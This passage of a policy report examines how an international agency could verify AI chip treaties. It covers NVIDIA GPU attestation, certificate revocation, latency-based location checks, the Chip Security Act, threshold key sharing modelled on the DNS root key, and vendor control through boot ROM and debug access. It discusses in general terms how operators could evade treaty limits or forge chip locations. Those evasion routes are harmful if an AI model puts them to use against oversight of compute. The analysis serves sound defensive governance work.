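| Verifier | judges the report | NVIDIA | the agency |
| Relying party | acts on the verdict | the customer | member governments |

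NVIDIA divides its part in attestation among three online services. The Remote Attestation Service is the verifier, and the Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service provides the reference values. The third uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to report whether a certificate has been revoked. It fits best under the endorser's role because it determines whether an earlier endorsement is still valid.

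Birkholz and colleagues also name a verifier owner, who sets the rules for judging reports. NVIDIA's rules require a GPU to be genuine and to run approved firmware. An agency could set different rules, for example by rejecting firmware that NVIDIA approves but that lacks a limit the treaty requires.

### One report, from request to verdict

Suppose a customer has rented an H100 in confidential mode and wants to check it before sending any data. The customer's software generates a nonce, which NVIDIA's *Attest GPU V3* specifies as 64 random hexadecimal characters, or 256 bits. It passes the nonce to the GPU, collects the signed report and the certificates, and sends everything to NVIDIA's verifier. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the checks behind the verdict, which could run in this order:

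1. The verifier confirms that the report's certificates lead to NVIDIA's root and have not expired. It asks the status service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them, and includes a nonce of its own so that nobody can pass off an old answer as current.
2. It checks the report's signature, the customer's nonce, and whether the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report.
3. It reads the versions of the driver and of the firmware stored on the board, and downloads a file of reference values for each.
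4. It checks the signatures on both files and asks the status service about the certificates behind those signatures.
5. It confirms that the two files do not both give a value for the same measurement, then compares their values with the report.

The verifier sends back a signed token with the overall result and the outcome of each check, including whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is enabled. The customer checks the token against public keys that NVIDIA also publishes, then decides whether to use the GPU.

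A GPU could pass all of these checks in the middle of a forbidden training run, because none of them covers how much it has computed, for what purpose, or where it is.

### The same report with the agency as verifier

A data centre may need to change only its settings to send the report to the agency. According to its PyPI listing, NVIDIA's attestation software lets the user choose a local or remote verifier and supply the remote one's address. The data centre could enter the address of the agency's server if that server accepted the same requests. The agency would then choose the nonce, run the five steps on its own computers, and sign the verdict with its own key.

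Each step that now relies on an NVIDIA server would then need a substitute:

| Call to NVIDIA | What could replace it | Does new firmware require NVIDIA's help? |
|---|---|---|
| Submit a report for a verdict | the agency's own verifier | no, if the report format stays the same |
| Fetch the keys that check NVIDIA's verdicts | the agency's own signing key | no |
| Fetch reference values for the driver | a saved copy for each version | yes |
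| Fetch reference values for the board's firmware | a saved copy for each version | yes |
| Ask whether the reference files' certificates are valid | one check when the agency saves each file | yes, once per file |
| Ask whether the GPU's certificates are valid | the agency's own status list | no, but the list needs constant upkeep |

Intel already runs a second verifier for NVIDIA's GPUs. Its Trust Authority service can check GPU reports locally instead of forwarding them to NVIDIA, but according to Intel, the local verifier still gets all its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. Intel offers it mainly so that a fault in NVIDIA's verifier does not hold up Intel's customers. An agency that copied this arrangement would issue the verdicts but depend on NVIDIA for most of the information behind them.

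An agency could easily save copies of NVIDIA's reference files. According to a page on the IETF's wiki, NVIDIA lists the files at a public address where anyone can download them. Each file covers a particular product and firmware release. The page's example, a file for one of NVIDIA's network cards, has a signing certificate valid from 2025 to the end of 2039. The agency could keep checking the signature on its copy for years, unless NVIDIA revoked the certificate.

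The agency should download the whole collection before any dispute, because NVIDIA can restrict access to it. NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 all three services would require a key tied to a customer account. This would let NVIDIA refuse particular users and see which firmware each user asks about. Asking NVIDIA for the status of a particular chip's certificate could also reveal which chip the agency was inspecting.

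### Reference values for new firmware

An archive cannot contain reference values for firmware that NVIDIA has not yet released. If the agency countersigns firmware, it can refuse to sign a release until NVIDIA delivers its reference values. Without that power, the agency would depend on the treaty or on NVIDIA's goodwill to get them.

The agency could also make its own reference values. It would install the new firmware on H100s in its laboratory, request reports, and save the measurements. It could then check whether a GPU in Texas was running the same firmware, but not whether that firmware was harmless. Some measurements might also differ between boards or settings without any tampering, and only NVIDIA could explain those differences with confidence.

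The network card's file is a small example of this difficulty. Four of its five reference values are hashes, and the fifth is a plain number. NVIDIA doesn't document the number's meaning for that card, so the wiki's contributors had to interpret it using the documentation of another NVIDIA product. An agency could match such a value without understanding what it was approving.

If the United States ordered NVIDIA to stop cooperating, the agency could still judge firmware it already had on file. When NVIDIA later fixed a security flaw, the host state would have to choose between old firmware that passed the agency's test and new firmware that the agency could not yet judge. A treaty should state in advance which choice counts as compliance.

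### Several judges for one report

Rival governments such as the United States and China could each judge the reports with their own verifier, alongside the agency's, because a report is a file that several verifiers can check. The verifiers should agree if they use the same rules, certificates and reference values. If one passed a report that another failed, their operators could compare inputs and find the reference file or status answer that differed.

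The parties judging the reports would first need to agree on the nonce. A nonce proves that a report is recent only to someone who knows that nobody could have predicted the nonce. If the agency chose it alone, China could not rule out that the agency had given it to an American operator a month earlier. Each government could instead send the agency a random number, and the agency could hash the numbers together. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces the 256 bits that NVIDIA's interface expects. Each government could recompute the hash and confirm that the GPU made its report after that government had sent its number.

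Birkholz and colleagues describe two routes a report can take. In the passport model, the device sends its report to a verifier, receives a signed verdict, and shows it to whoever asks (the relying party). In the background-check model, the relying party receives the report itself and forwards it to a verifier. The background-check model suits governments that have their own verifiers. A smaller state might prefer a signed verdict from the agency, which it could check with a single key even if the chips came from several vendors.

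Sharing full reports reveals which machines run firmware with known flaws, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers can use this information to choose targets. A plain pass or fail from the agency reveals much less, but it requires every government to trust the agency's work.

NVIDIA says its verifier runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can itself produce attestation reports. An agency could run its verifier the same way to show its members which checking program it was using. The proof would depend on the keys of the company that made the server's processor, and researchers have already extracted such keys from Intel and AMD processors.

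### The power to revoke

Whoever publishes certificate status can make a sound chip fail verification. NVIDIA's status service reports each certificate as good, revoked or unknown. NVIDIA's rules treat an unknown certificate as invalid, so removing a chip's record from the server could make the chip fail, even without an announced revocation.

The effect depends on which certificate the publisher revokes:

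- Revoking the certificate for one H100's identity key affects that chip.
- Revoking the certificate for the chip model affects every H100.
- Revoking the certificate behind a reference file affects every GPU that needs that file, even though the GPUs' own certificates are still good.

An H100 keeps computing after its certificate is revoked. But if a regulator renewed licences only for chips whose reports passed, a chip with a revoked certificate would stop working when its licence expired.

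An agency with its own status list could overrule NVIDIA's revocations, but it should not ignore them, because NVIDIA may be the first to learn that someone has stolen a key. The agency could treat each revocation as a reason to inspect the chip. Even if the agency accepted the chip, a cloud company's customers might still rely on NVIDIA's verifier and reject it, so NVIDIA would keep some commercial power over the host state's data centres.

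The agency would then have the same power, and a corrupt official or a hacker could make a rival's chips fail verification. This would be harder to notice if the agency answered requests for a certificate's status one at a time, because a server they controlled could report the certificate as good to one government and revoked to another. If the agency published a signed list of all revocations to every member on a fixed schedule, governments could compare copies. The network card's certificate gives addresses for both a live status service and a downloadable list, so NVIDIA already supports both methods for some products.

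A certificate can also be put on hold, which revokes it temporarily. NVIDIA's verifier attaches a warning when it finds a hold, but the company's published list of checks does not make clear whether the GPU then passes. An agency could put a suspect chip's certificate on hold, inspect the chip within a set number of days, and then restore the certificate or revoke it permanently.

If a simple outage made the agency's server unreachable, nobody could get a current status, and a strict verifier would fail every chip. A grace period of a week would prevent this, but it would also give a thief a week to use a stolen key. Several servers in different countries would allow a shorter period.

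### NVIDIA's location checks

NVIDIA has also begun to judge where the GPUs it has sold are located. TRT World described the feature before its release as an optional software update that would use the GPUs' confidential-computing functions. A program on the customer's servers would monitor the GPUs, and the system would estimate their location from how long messages took to travel to and from servers run by NVIDIA. According to Infobae, NVIDIA presented the product, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their chips' performance. The company confirmed that the software could identify which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it would help against smuggling.

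The method works because messages cannot travel faster than light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the question came from at most 1,000 kilometres away. A GPU that answered a server in Singapore this quickly could not be in mainland China. A slow reply proves very little, because an operator can delay it. The result also depends on the GPU signing the reply with a key that nobody has copied. If the monitoring program answered in its place, or an operator had the key on a computer in Singapore, the GPU could be anywhere.

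On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence software for "non-US Neocloud providers", newer cloud companies outside the United States that mostly rent out GPUs. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The stated purpose is to verify the chips' identity and location for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. NVIDIA will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

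In the IETF's terms, the GPU is the attester and BIS is a relying party. The verifier is harder to identify. NVIDIA's announcement describes a tool that customers use to verify their own products, while TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* describes one that NVIDIA uses to verify them. If the location estimates still rely on delays to NVIDIA's servers, NVIDIA takes part in every judgement, no matter who reads the result.

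NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the results. Infobae reports that in October NVIDIA told a journalist who asked about tracking that the known diversion of controlled American products was insignificant. A company that sells the chips might prefer not to find many missing. It could also be too quick to accuse a customer if its own government were threatening its export licences.

The software went from optional to required in about a year, without any keys being moved. NVIDIA probably has leverage because its customers want to buy more GPUs and receive support. TechRadar notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalties for refusing. An agency that sells nothing would need the host state's law, or control over licences, to get the same cooperation.

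### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon make some form of checking compulsory. Sponsors introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. On 4 December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval they needed the day before. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with the negotiations. Both chambers still had to pass the defence act, but Congress has done so every year for half a century.

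The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The March text, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), allows software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms. Periodic inspections or location checks could satisfy the requirement, and Commerce would choose the mechanism. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so the people being inspected could remove evidence beforehand. Her objection applies equally to an agency's inspections. According to The Standard, the bill would also make chipmakers notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

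In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him, though never in writing, that the company could meet them. Although NVIDIA has not confirmed his account, its November announcement makes it harder to argue that the requirements are infeasible, at least for locating chips whose operators cooperate.

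The bill would help the government find diverted chips but would not let anyone disable them. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 under which an advanced chip would have to verify a licence before going online. Under such a law, whoever judged the chip's report could also decide whether the chip ran.

### Moving the location servers to the agency

An agency could run its own timing servers without replacing any fused key. NVIDIA, or the agency with NVIDIA's help, would have to change the monitoring program so that it contacted the new servers. The agency would need servers in many countries, because each one can confirm only that a chip is nearby. It would also need to guard them, because if someone secretly moved a server from Singapore to Shenzhen, smuggled chips in Shenzhen would appear to be in Singapore.

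The largest change would be who receives the results. Under NVIDIA's requirement, foreign companies give evidence about their chips for the American government to use, while cloud companies in the United States have no matching duty. Under a treaty, the agency would have to check American data centres too and send its findings to all members. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned NVIDIA about whether location checks could serve as a backdoor, which NVIDIA denies.

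The agency would then hold a map of its members' largest computing sites, which would be useful to military planners. It could avoid collecting exact positions by checking only whether each chip was close enough to the site its operator had declared, and telling governments yes or no. Inspectors would still need to visit, since a timing check cannot detect undeclared chips.

NVIDIA would keep some influence through the monitoring program, which it writes and updates. If the program ran on the operator's server and handled the GPU's replies, the agency would need to review its code and approve each new version, as with firmware. A program that only passed the agency's question to the GPU and returned the signed answer would need less review, but the GPU's firmware would have to sign quickly enough for the timing to be informative.

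## How could an international body hold keys that no one state can use?

An agency with the powers described so far would hold several keys, including those for approving firmware, certifying chips and signing the list of revoked certificates. If it kept them in a safe at its headquarters, the host government could send police to open the safe, and any other government could try to recruit the official who had the combination. The agency could make both much harder by dividing each key among holders in different countries, so that several of them must cooperate to sign anything.

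### Dividing a key

The standard method for splitting a secret among several holders, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that it takes two points to fix a straight line. Suppose the secret is the number 5, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line f(x) = 5 + 3x, which has the value 5 at x = 0. All sums wrap around at 11, as hours wrap around at 12 on a clock. The first holder gets f(1) = 8, the second gets f(2) = 0, and the third gets f(3) = 3. Any two of them can work out the line and read off the secret at x = 0. One holder alone learns nothing, because for every possible secret from 0 to 10, some line passes through both that value at x = 0 and the holder's point.

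To require k holders instead of two, the dealer uses a curve with k − 1 random coefficients, which takes at least k points to determine. For a 384-bit signing key, the sums wrap around at a 116-digit prime number.

Splitting a key into shares protects it only while it is in storage. The dealer who makes the shares has seen the whole key, and the holders have to rebuild it on some machine each time they want to sign. Anyone who controls that machine can copy the key and then sign without the shares.

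### A key that nobody has ever held

Joint key generation creates the shares without a dealer. Each holder picks its own secret and curve, and privately sends every other holder a different point on that curve. Each holder then adds up its points. Adding curves together gives another curve, so the totals are shares of a new secret, the sum of the holders' secrets. Nobody computes that sum, and fewer than k holders cannot work it out even if they pool everything they know. The holders also publish check values, which expose anyone who sends inconsistent points and let everyone compute the verification key.

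To sign firmware, k of the n holders each use their own share of the signing key to compute a piece of the signature. The pieces combine into a threshold signature, which fewer than k holders cannot produce. The holders never bring their shares together, so one can work in Brasília and another in Jakarta. The chip checks the signature against a single verification key in the usual way. An agency could therefore use this method on chips already sold if it could get its verification key into them.

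Under the k-of-n rule that Petrie and Aarne propose for future hardware, each holder has a complete key rather than a share of one. Separate signatures show which states approved an update, whereas a threshold signature usually doesn't. But the chip needs room to store every key, as well as code to count the signatures. Most chips already sold could get these only through an update from the vendor. Separate keys may still be necessary for ML-DSA, the quantum-resistant signature scheme in Caliptra, because its signatures are much harder to produce jointly than elliptic-curve ones.

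### Seven shares and two rivals

The holders of any k of the n shares can sign together. Blocking a signature takes n − k + 1 shares, because that leaves the other holders with fewer than k. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the number as n − k, which is one too few. If signing requires five of seven parties and two refuse, the other five can still sign.

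Suppose two rival states, A and B, hold two shares each, and three neutral countries hold one each.

| Shares needed to sign (k) | Who can sign over B's objection | Who can block | Shares the holders can afford to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A and any two neutrals | both rivals together, or one rival and two neutrals | 3 |
| 5 | A and all three neutrals | one rival and one neutral, or all three neutrals | 2 |
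| 6 | nobody | either rival alone, or any two neutrals | 1 |
| 7 | nobody | any single holder | 0 |

At k = 5, B is safe from hostile firmware as long as one neutral country resists pressure from A. B may not be able to rely on this if A is a major trading partner or military ally of all three neutral countries. At k = 6, B can block hostile firmware without help, but it can also block firmware that everyone else needs.

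Adding more neutral holders would not remove this choice. The other holders can sign over B's objection if their shares reach k, and otherwise B can block them. Any threshold that protects B from abuse therefore also gives B a veto.

### Vetoes and votes in the flexHEG proposal

*International Security Applications* favors giving several parties a veto over rule changes in flexHEG, the proposed enclosure with its own guarantee processor. Every guarantee processor would be assembled with the verification keys of a small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, and all of them would have to sign any change to the rules. Smaller states could join together as one approver.

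If every approver had to agree, the one least worried about a risk would decide whether the rules addressed it. If five approvers wanted to limit some kind of training and the sixth thought it harmless, there would be no limit. Each additional approver makes a holdout more likely and slows agreement, which could matter if AI develops quickly.

The paper also discusses voting, with more votes for some states than others and perhaps a few for large companies. The example with k = 5 works this way. Under such a system, a majority could write a rule to slow a type of chip or model that one state mainly uses, out of hostility or to force that state to share its technology. The paper discusses forbidding such rules in advance, but says it is hard to define "disadvantages a particular state" precisely enough for a chip to enforce. It therefore predicts that major states will insist on something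 close to a veto, which would mean k = 6 in the example. They might accept less if they were unsure who would lead in AI, since a majority could then restrain whichever state came out ahead.

### An urgent fix

Suppose researchers find a flaw that lets operators switch off a treaty's limit on training, and the vendor writes a fix in two days. At k = 6, A could refuse to sign the fix, either to win a concession on something else or because it was using the flaw itself. At k = 5, B and the three neutrals could release the fix without A. But they could also release firmware that slowed A's data centres and call it a fix, and A's chips would accept it.

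Some flaws mainly hurt the operator, such as the one in Intel's FPGAs that might have let an attacker disable the chips. The host state wants these fixes, so the agency can leave installation to the operator. A state that distrusts a fix can decline it and accept the risk to its own chips. *International Security Applications* describes a general version of this, a "ratchet", in which operators install only the updates they want, so in practice the rules can only loosen. The paper acknowledges that a ratchet cannot force anyone to repair a flaw in the original limits.

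To fix flaws that help an operator evade the limits, the agency could use two threshold keys. Firmware signed with the first, at k = 6, would run indefinitely. Firmware signed with the second, at k = 5, would expire after 30 days unless the holders also approved it at k = 6. A could examine this emergency firmware but not veto it, and would have to tolerate it for at most a month. The chip would also have to limit how many emergency versions it accepted in a row, or B and the neutrals could sign a new one every month. Before any emergency, the vendor would have to install firmware that can distinguish the keys and measure time.

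### The internet's root key

People from many countries already share control of an important key. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC signs the answers, in a chain that leads up to a single root key. Resolvers, the computers that look up addresses for users and are often run by internet providers, hold the public half of that key, which checks signatures. ICANN, a non-profit organisation based in California, manages the private half through an affiliate that performs the IANA functions.

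The root key signs only a short list of other keys. The most important belongs to Verisign, an American company, which uses it to sign the root zone, the top-level directory of the DNS. Using the root key requires a ceremony, which is a meeting with an elaborate script, but Verisign can sign with its own key without a new ceremony each time.

The DNS root key is stored in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign without releasing the key. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), using a module takes at least seven people in four roles. A ceremony administrator and a witness open the safe room together, and two controllers give access to the safes. Three of the seven crypto officers assigned to the site then unlock deposit boxes with their own physical keys and take out the cards that activate the module. The operator records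 all access to the site on video.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the officers' cards to go into the module one at a time and enough officers to stay while it is active. The policy publishes the PIN that every card shares, 11223344, so security evidently does not depend on it. Seven other people hold recovery shares, and any five of them can rebuild the master key that encrypts the backups. The officers and the recovery holders must come from outside ICANN, its affiliate and Verisign.

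According to the practice statement, the chance of finding a group of insiders willing to collude is less than one in a million if 5% of the people involved are dishonest. On the same assumption, the chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about one in 266. Much of the protection therefore comes from needing the other four people too. The calculation also assumes that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's, which would not hold if a government ordered all of them to cooperate. Likewise, in the example of seven shares, A's two shares would always be used together, so there would be five independent parties.

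The people in these roles come from several countries. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists fourteen current officers, seven for each of two sites, and only one is American. Jiankang Yao of China has held a recovery share since 2010, and Dmitry Burkov of Russia was an officer until 2023. Two of the seven recovery holders are American, so the other five could meet the recovery threshold without them. ICANN selects all of them as individuals from the technical community, and none represents a government.

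### What stayed in the United States

Both sites are in the United States. DNSSEC Deployment Initiative's *ICANN names trusted community representatives* (2010) places a June 2010 ceremony in Culpeper, Virginia, and Branscombe's *Key change* (2026) describes one in El Segundo, California, in August 2026. IANA's policy requires each site to store everything needed to activate the modules and use the signing key. An officer from Zimbabwe or Chile therefore takes home the key to a deposit box, while the card inside the box stays in the United States. American police with a warrant could drill the box open without the officer. The foreign officers make it hard for ICANN's staff to misuse the signing key secretly, but they are a weak defence against the host state.

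The ceremonies can also go ahead without the officers in the room. ICANN says the COVID-19 pandemic temporarily forced remote-only attendance, which suggests that people in the building handled the cards. The policy also calls for emergency procedures in case too few of the outside representatives can attend. An agency would need similar procedures, but each one would reveal to the agency's opponents a way to use the key without its usual holders.

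In 2010, ICANN ran the root zone key "on behalf of the U.S. Department of Commerce", according to the practice statement quoted in DNSSEC Deployment Initiative's *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* (2010). The US government gave up this role in 2016. The key's operator now works under a contract from ICANN, as does Verisign, which used to have an agreement with the US government. The key and the buildings stayed the same when the contracts changed. Resolvers kept trusting the 2010 key until October 2018, so for two years the new arrangement depended on a key made under the old one.

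Countries that distrust the United States have tolerated this arrangement for the DNS root key, but that is limited evidence that they would accept it for AI chips. An operator can remove or replace the root key in a DNS resolver, but not the keys fused into a chip. Forged DNS answers are also useful mainly against people whose traffic the forger can intercept, while forged firmware could disable a country's data centres.

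ICANN's system is designed to rely on a trusted location, because each module holds the whole root key and the officers share only the means of switching the module on. If the agency instead generated its key jointly and used threshold signatures, no building would contain the whole key, and a search of any one site would yield at most the shares kept there.

The division of work between the root key and Verisign's key would still be useful. An agency could keep its main key under a high threshold and use it to authorise a working key for routine tasks, such as signing lists of revoked certificates. The office holding the working key would have considerable power between ceremonies. IANA's policy limits Verisign's equivalent power by making every root key signature expire within 21 days, after which Verisign's key needs a new signature.

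IANA's operator must be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, which would be slow for a security fix. The DNS can tolerate that delay because the operator signs in advance, normally up to 180 days before a signature expires. An agency could do the same for renewals of existing firmware, but it could not sign a fix that had not yet been written. For urgent firmware, the key holders would have to be able to sign from their own countries within hours.

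IANA (2026) reports that the root key passed its sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions for the period ending in November 2025. But the audits check only whether the operator followed its own rules, and a rival state would want to know more than that.

### Replacing the root key

ICANN planned its first root key change for 2017, postponed it, and carried it out in October 2018. It found no sign that the change had persistently harmed a significant number of users.

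The second change of the root key took place on 11 October 2026. According to APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026), IANA had published the new key on its website in July 2024 and added it to the root zone in January 2025. Resolvers that update themselves trust a new key only after observing it for at least 30 days in lists signed with a key they already trust. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the new key. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that ICANN announced on 15 October that the change had gone as planned, although it was still assessing reports of some affected systems. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

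Wessels and Arends explain in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that ICANN retired a replacement root zone key it had made in 2023 because the security modules holding it were losing support, and then had to make another for the new modules. An international agency would similarly depend on whoever made its modules, and rival states would probably argue over whose to buy. Jointly generated key shares would help here too, because the holders could use modules from different makers.

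ICANN also published the new key nearly two years before it was needed, which would have allowed an earlier switch in an emergency, according to a notice on the Menog mailing list. An agency could likewise put a reserve verification key into chips at the first handover and give the matching shares to a second group of holders. If the first key were lost or stolen, the agency could switch chips to the reserve key, provided their firmware allowed it.

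### Police, courts and locations

An agency has to count its shares by location as well as by holder. Suppose the three neutral holders all kept their shares at the agency's headquarters, while A and B kept theirs at home. At k = 5, the host country could block every signature by seizing the three shares. If the host were allied with A, the two would have five shares and could sign anything. So no country should have enough shares on its territory to sign or, ideally, to block.

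A treaty can make the agency's premises immune from search, as treaties do for embassies. ICANN has no such immunity. Immunity makes a raid more politically damaging, but a government that thought its security was at stake might raid the premises anyway. The agency's staff and holders also have home countries, where a court could order them to hand over a share and keep quiet about it. If the holders were individuals, as in ICANN's system, the agency should not choose too many who live in the same country or in countries that act together.

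A government could also collect shares one at a time over many years. The holders can defeat this by refreshing their shares. They jointly generate shares of the number zero and add them to their existing shares, which changes every share but not the key. In the earlier example, they might add the line 4x to 5 + 3x, giving 5 + 7x. The shares change from 8, 0 and 3 to 1, 8 and 4, while the secret remains 5. A government that combined the first holder's old share with the second holder's new one would get the wrong secret, 8. If the holders refreshed their shares every month, the government would have to get k shares within the same month.

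Refreshing the shares would not prevent an open order to sign. An agency can only make such orders visible, for example by publishing the hash of everything it signs and having each holder keep its own list. If a chip reported firmware missing from the public list, the members would know that someone had misused at least k shares, but the signature would not show whose they were.

### Lost shares

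A lost share has the same effect as a permanent refusal. At k = 6, the group can still sign after losing one share but not after losing two. A state that wanted a permanent veto could claim that a fire had destroyed both its shares.

IANA requires every recovery holder to prove once a year that they still have their share. If three of the seven shares were lost, the remaining four could not rebuild the master key. IANA's policy covers this case and, as a last resort, allows for making a new root key. But if an agency lost a key that was fused into chips with no reserve key, nobody could update those chips again. If their firmware also needed regular renewal, they would all stop working when the last renewal expired.

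Holders can divide each share again to make losses less likely without changing the balance between states. B could split each of its two shares among three ministries so that any two ministries could reconstruct it, and the share would survive a fire at one of them. B would still control two shares. As long as k holders remain, they can also jointly replace a lost share without rebuilding the key.

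### When a member leaves

Suppose A withdraws with its two shares. The holders of the other five can remove A by dividing their shares among a new set of holders, who combine the pieces into new shares of the same key, so the verification key in the chips stays the same. But this procedure needs as many shares as signing does. At k = 5, B and all three neutrals can complete it if they agree. At k = 6, the threshold that gives A a veto, they are one share short, so A can disable the agency by leaving, because it can no longer sign anything with that key.

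Even a successful transfer to new holders does not destroy the old shares. At k = 5, A could still sign if it persuaded the three neutrals to use the old shares they had promised to delete. The old shares become useless only when fewer than k survive, which at k = 5 means at least three of the seven holders must have deleted theirs. Like a vendor, a holder can't prove that it kept no copy. Security modules that refuse to export shares would make a hidden copy less likely. Switching the chips to a new key would be safer, where they have a reserve key or a list of signers that can be updated.

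The agreement would also have to specify what happens to A's chips after A leaves. If they kept the agency's key, A's rival would still have a say in firmware for A's data centres. Before joining, A would probably insist on a clause requiring the agency to release A's chips after a notice period. The other members would want enough notice to respond.

Petrie and colleagues point out that even a ruleset enforced by the chips cannot permanently bind a state that makes its own AI chips, because the state can gradually replace them with chips that lack the mechanism. A state that must import its chips cannot do this, so it has more reason to ask for a veto or a right to have its chips released.

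## What control stays with the maker after a handover?

Even if an agency received everything that a handover can give it, NVIDIA would still know the chips better, because it designed them. The agency would use its own keys to approve the chips' firmware, its certificates to confirm their identities, and its verifier to check their reports. Holders in several countries would have to cooperate before anyone could use those keys.

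A second company also helped make the chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that a few companies dominate the supply of AI hardware, with NVIDIA leading in design and TSMC in fabrication. NVIDIA decides what the circuits do, and TSMC prints them in silicon. Either company could add a hidden function, possibly without the other's knowledge.

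The agency can't rule out copies of the identity keys. Besides those, six kinds of control could remain:

| What stays with the vendor | Can the agency close it? | Can the agency detect misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Boot code fixed in the silicon | No | Only by reading the code out of sampled chips |
| The signature on the first firmware stage | Yes, with a spare key and revocation fuses, or with a countersignature | Yes, if the unalterable boot code measures that stage honestly |
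| Debug access | Yes, if a fuse can shut it permanently | Partly, from the debug settings in reports |
| The override command | Yes, if the vendor lets owners disable it | Yes, if reports count changes of ownership |
| Flaws the vendor has not disclosed | Only those in updatable firmware, once someone finds them | Rarely |
| Functions hidden in the circuits | No | Only if examiners recognise them |

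The agency has to tolerate whatever it can neither close nor detect.

### What the agency can close

A vendor that signs the first firmware stage keeps some control over the firmware that runs after it, even though that first stage is small. On an OpenTitan chip, the vendor-signed stage authenticates the owner's firmware and restricts its access to the chip's most sensitive parts, as MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) explain in *MJOLNIR*, a paper on finding flaws in such designs. An agency could write faultless firmware and still have it run within limits set by the vendor. The agency should therefore treat this signature as the most important one to take over or countersign.

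Debug access is easier to close if the chip has a fuse that disables it. The agency could ask NVIDIA for its debugging credentials, burn the fuse, and confirm on a few chips that the credentials no longer work. A chip without such a fuse can still report its debug settings, and the agency can reject any report that shows an open port. That protects against access by the documented route, but access by an undocumented route might not change the report. The override command is even easier to remove if the vendor lets owners disable it.

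Handing over the keys does not change the boot ROM. If its code contains a flaw, someone who knows about the flaw may be able to run unapproved firmware. Such a flaw works like a signing key that the agency cannot revoke. Researchers have found flaws in the boot ROM of Apple devices that no software update could repair.

The vendor is likely to learn of hardware flaws before anyone else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of RAND and his colleagues, cites Intel's statement that it had found all 21 of one year's hardware vulnerabilities internally. The paper treats this as a sign of how rarely chip companies invite outside laboratories to attack their products. It also means that a vendor could know of a flaw for months and, if its government asked, say nothing.

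### Keys in hardware that the verifier does not trust

Research on hardware security often assumes that the factory may be hostile but the designer is honest. Baker and colleagues consider the harder case of a state that is checking an agreement and trusts neither. They identify two problems with keys. Someone has to generate the private keys inside the hardware without keeping copies, and someone has to stop the designer from abusing its usual authority to sign firmware updates.

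To limit the designer's signing power, they recommend secure revocation, which they call a common feature of cryptographic systems, so a stolen key need not be a permanent weakness. They also suggest that a verifier could use revocation to take over firmware approval. They name key generation as a problem but propose no specific fix.

Optimism about revocation is much better justified for some chips than for others. Revocation doesn't help on a chip with a single key, and on a chip with reserve keys the agency would still need evidence that it had worked. The chip could report that its fuses mark the vendor's key as revoked while its boot ROM contained a second vendor key that no fuse controls. An inspector could test the known key by offering the chip firmware signed with it, which the chip should reject. To rule out a key that the vendor had never mentioned, the inspector would have to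 examine the boot ROM.

### Disclosing the design

Baker and colleagues divide such an examination into four steps. The vendor discloses the design, the verifier confirms that the chip matches it, experts search it for weaknesses, and someone fixes or works around them. They apply these steps to everything from the operating system down to the circuits, and the lower layers are by far the hardest.

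Engineers write a chip's design as text in a hardware description language, which resembles a programming language. Software translates this text into a list of circuits and connections, then turns the list into a layout, the drawing the factory works from. The agency would have to confirm that the text contains nothing harmful, that the layout does what the text describes, and that the finished chip matches the layout.

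Chips can't be checked as simply as firmware can with reproducible builds. The software that translates a design into a layout may not give the same result twice, and Baker and colleagues quote an estimate that designing a single modern chip uses 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. They suggest recovering the list of circuits from the layout and comparing it with the vendor's, as chip companies already do when they investigate failures or patent disputes. But the researchers still list checking a scanned layout against a design written in a hardware description language as an open problem.

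Even with an open design, a vendor could build a published root of trust such as Caliptra into its chip and let a different, undisclosed processor make the real decisions. Baker and colleagues therefore want the verifier to confirm that the root of trust is connected to the rest of the chip and is not a decoy. They also warn that malicious firmware could hide itself when it measures itself, so they propose reading the first-stage code directly from the memory in which the chip stores it, under a microscope if necessary.

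Disclosure on this scale would reveal far more of the vendor's secrets than showing its start-up code. Baker and colleagues suggest that the loss of secrecy may be smaller than it looks, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design of leading AI chips. NVIDIA is unlikely to find that persuasive, since a stolen copy does not let every competitor read the design legally. The agency could more realistically ask for only the design of the security processors, their boot code, and every connection through which another part of the chip can reach them.

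### Taking sampled chips apart

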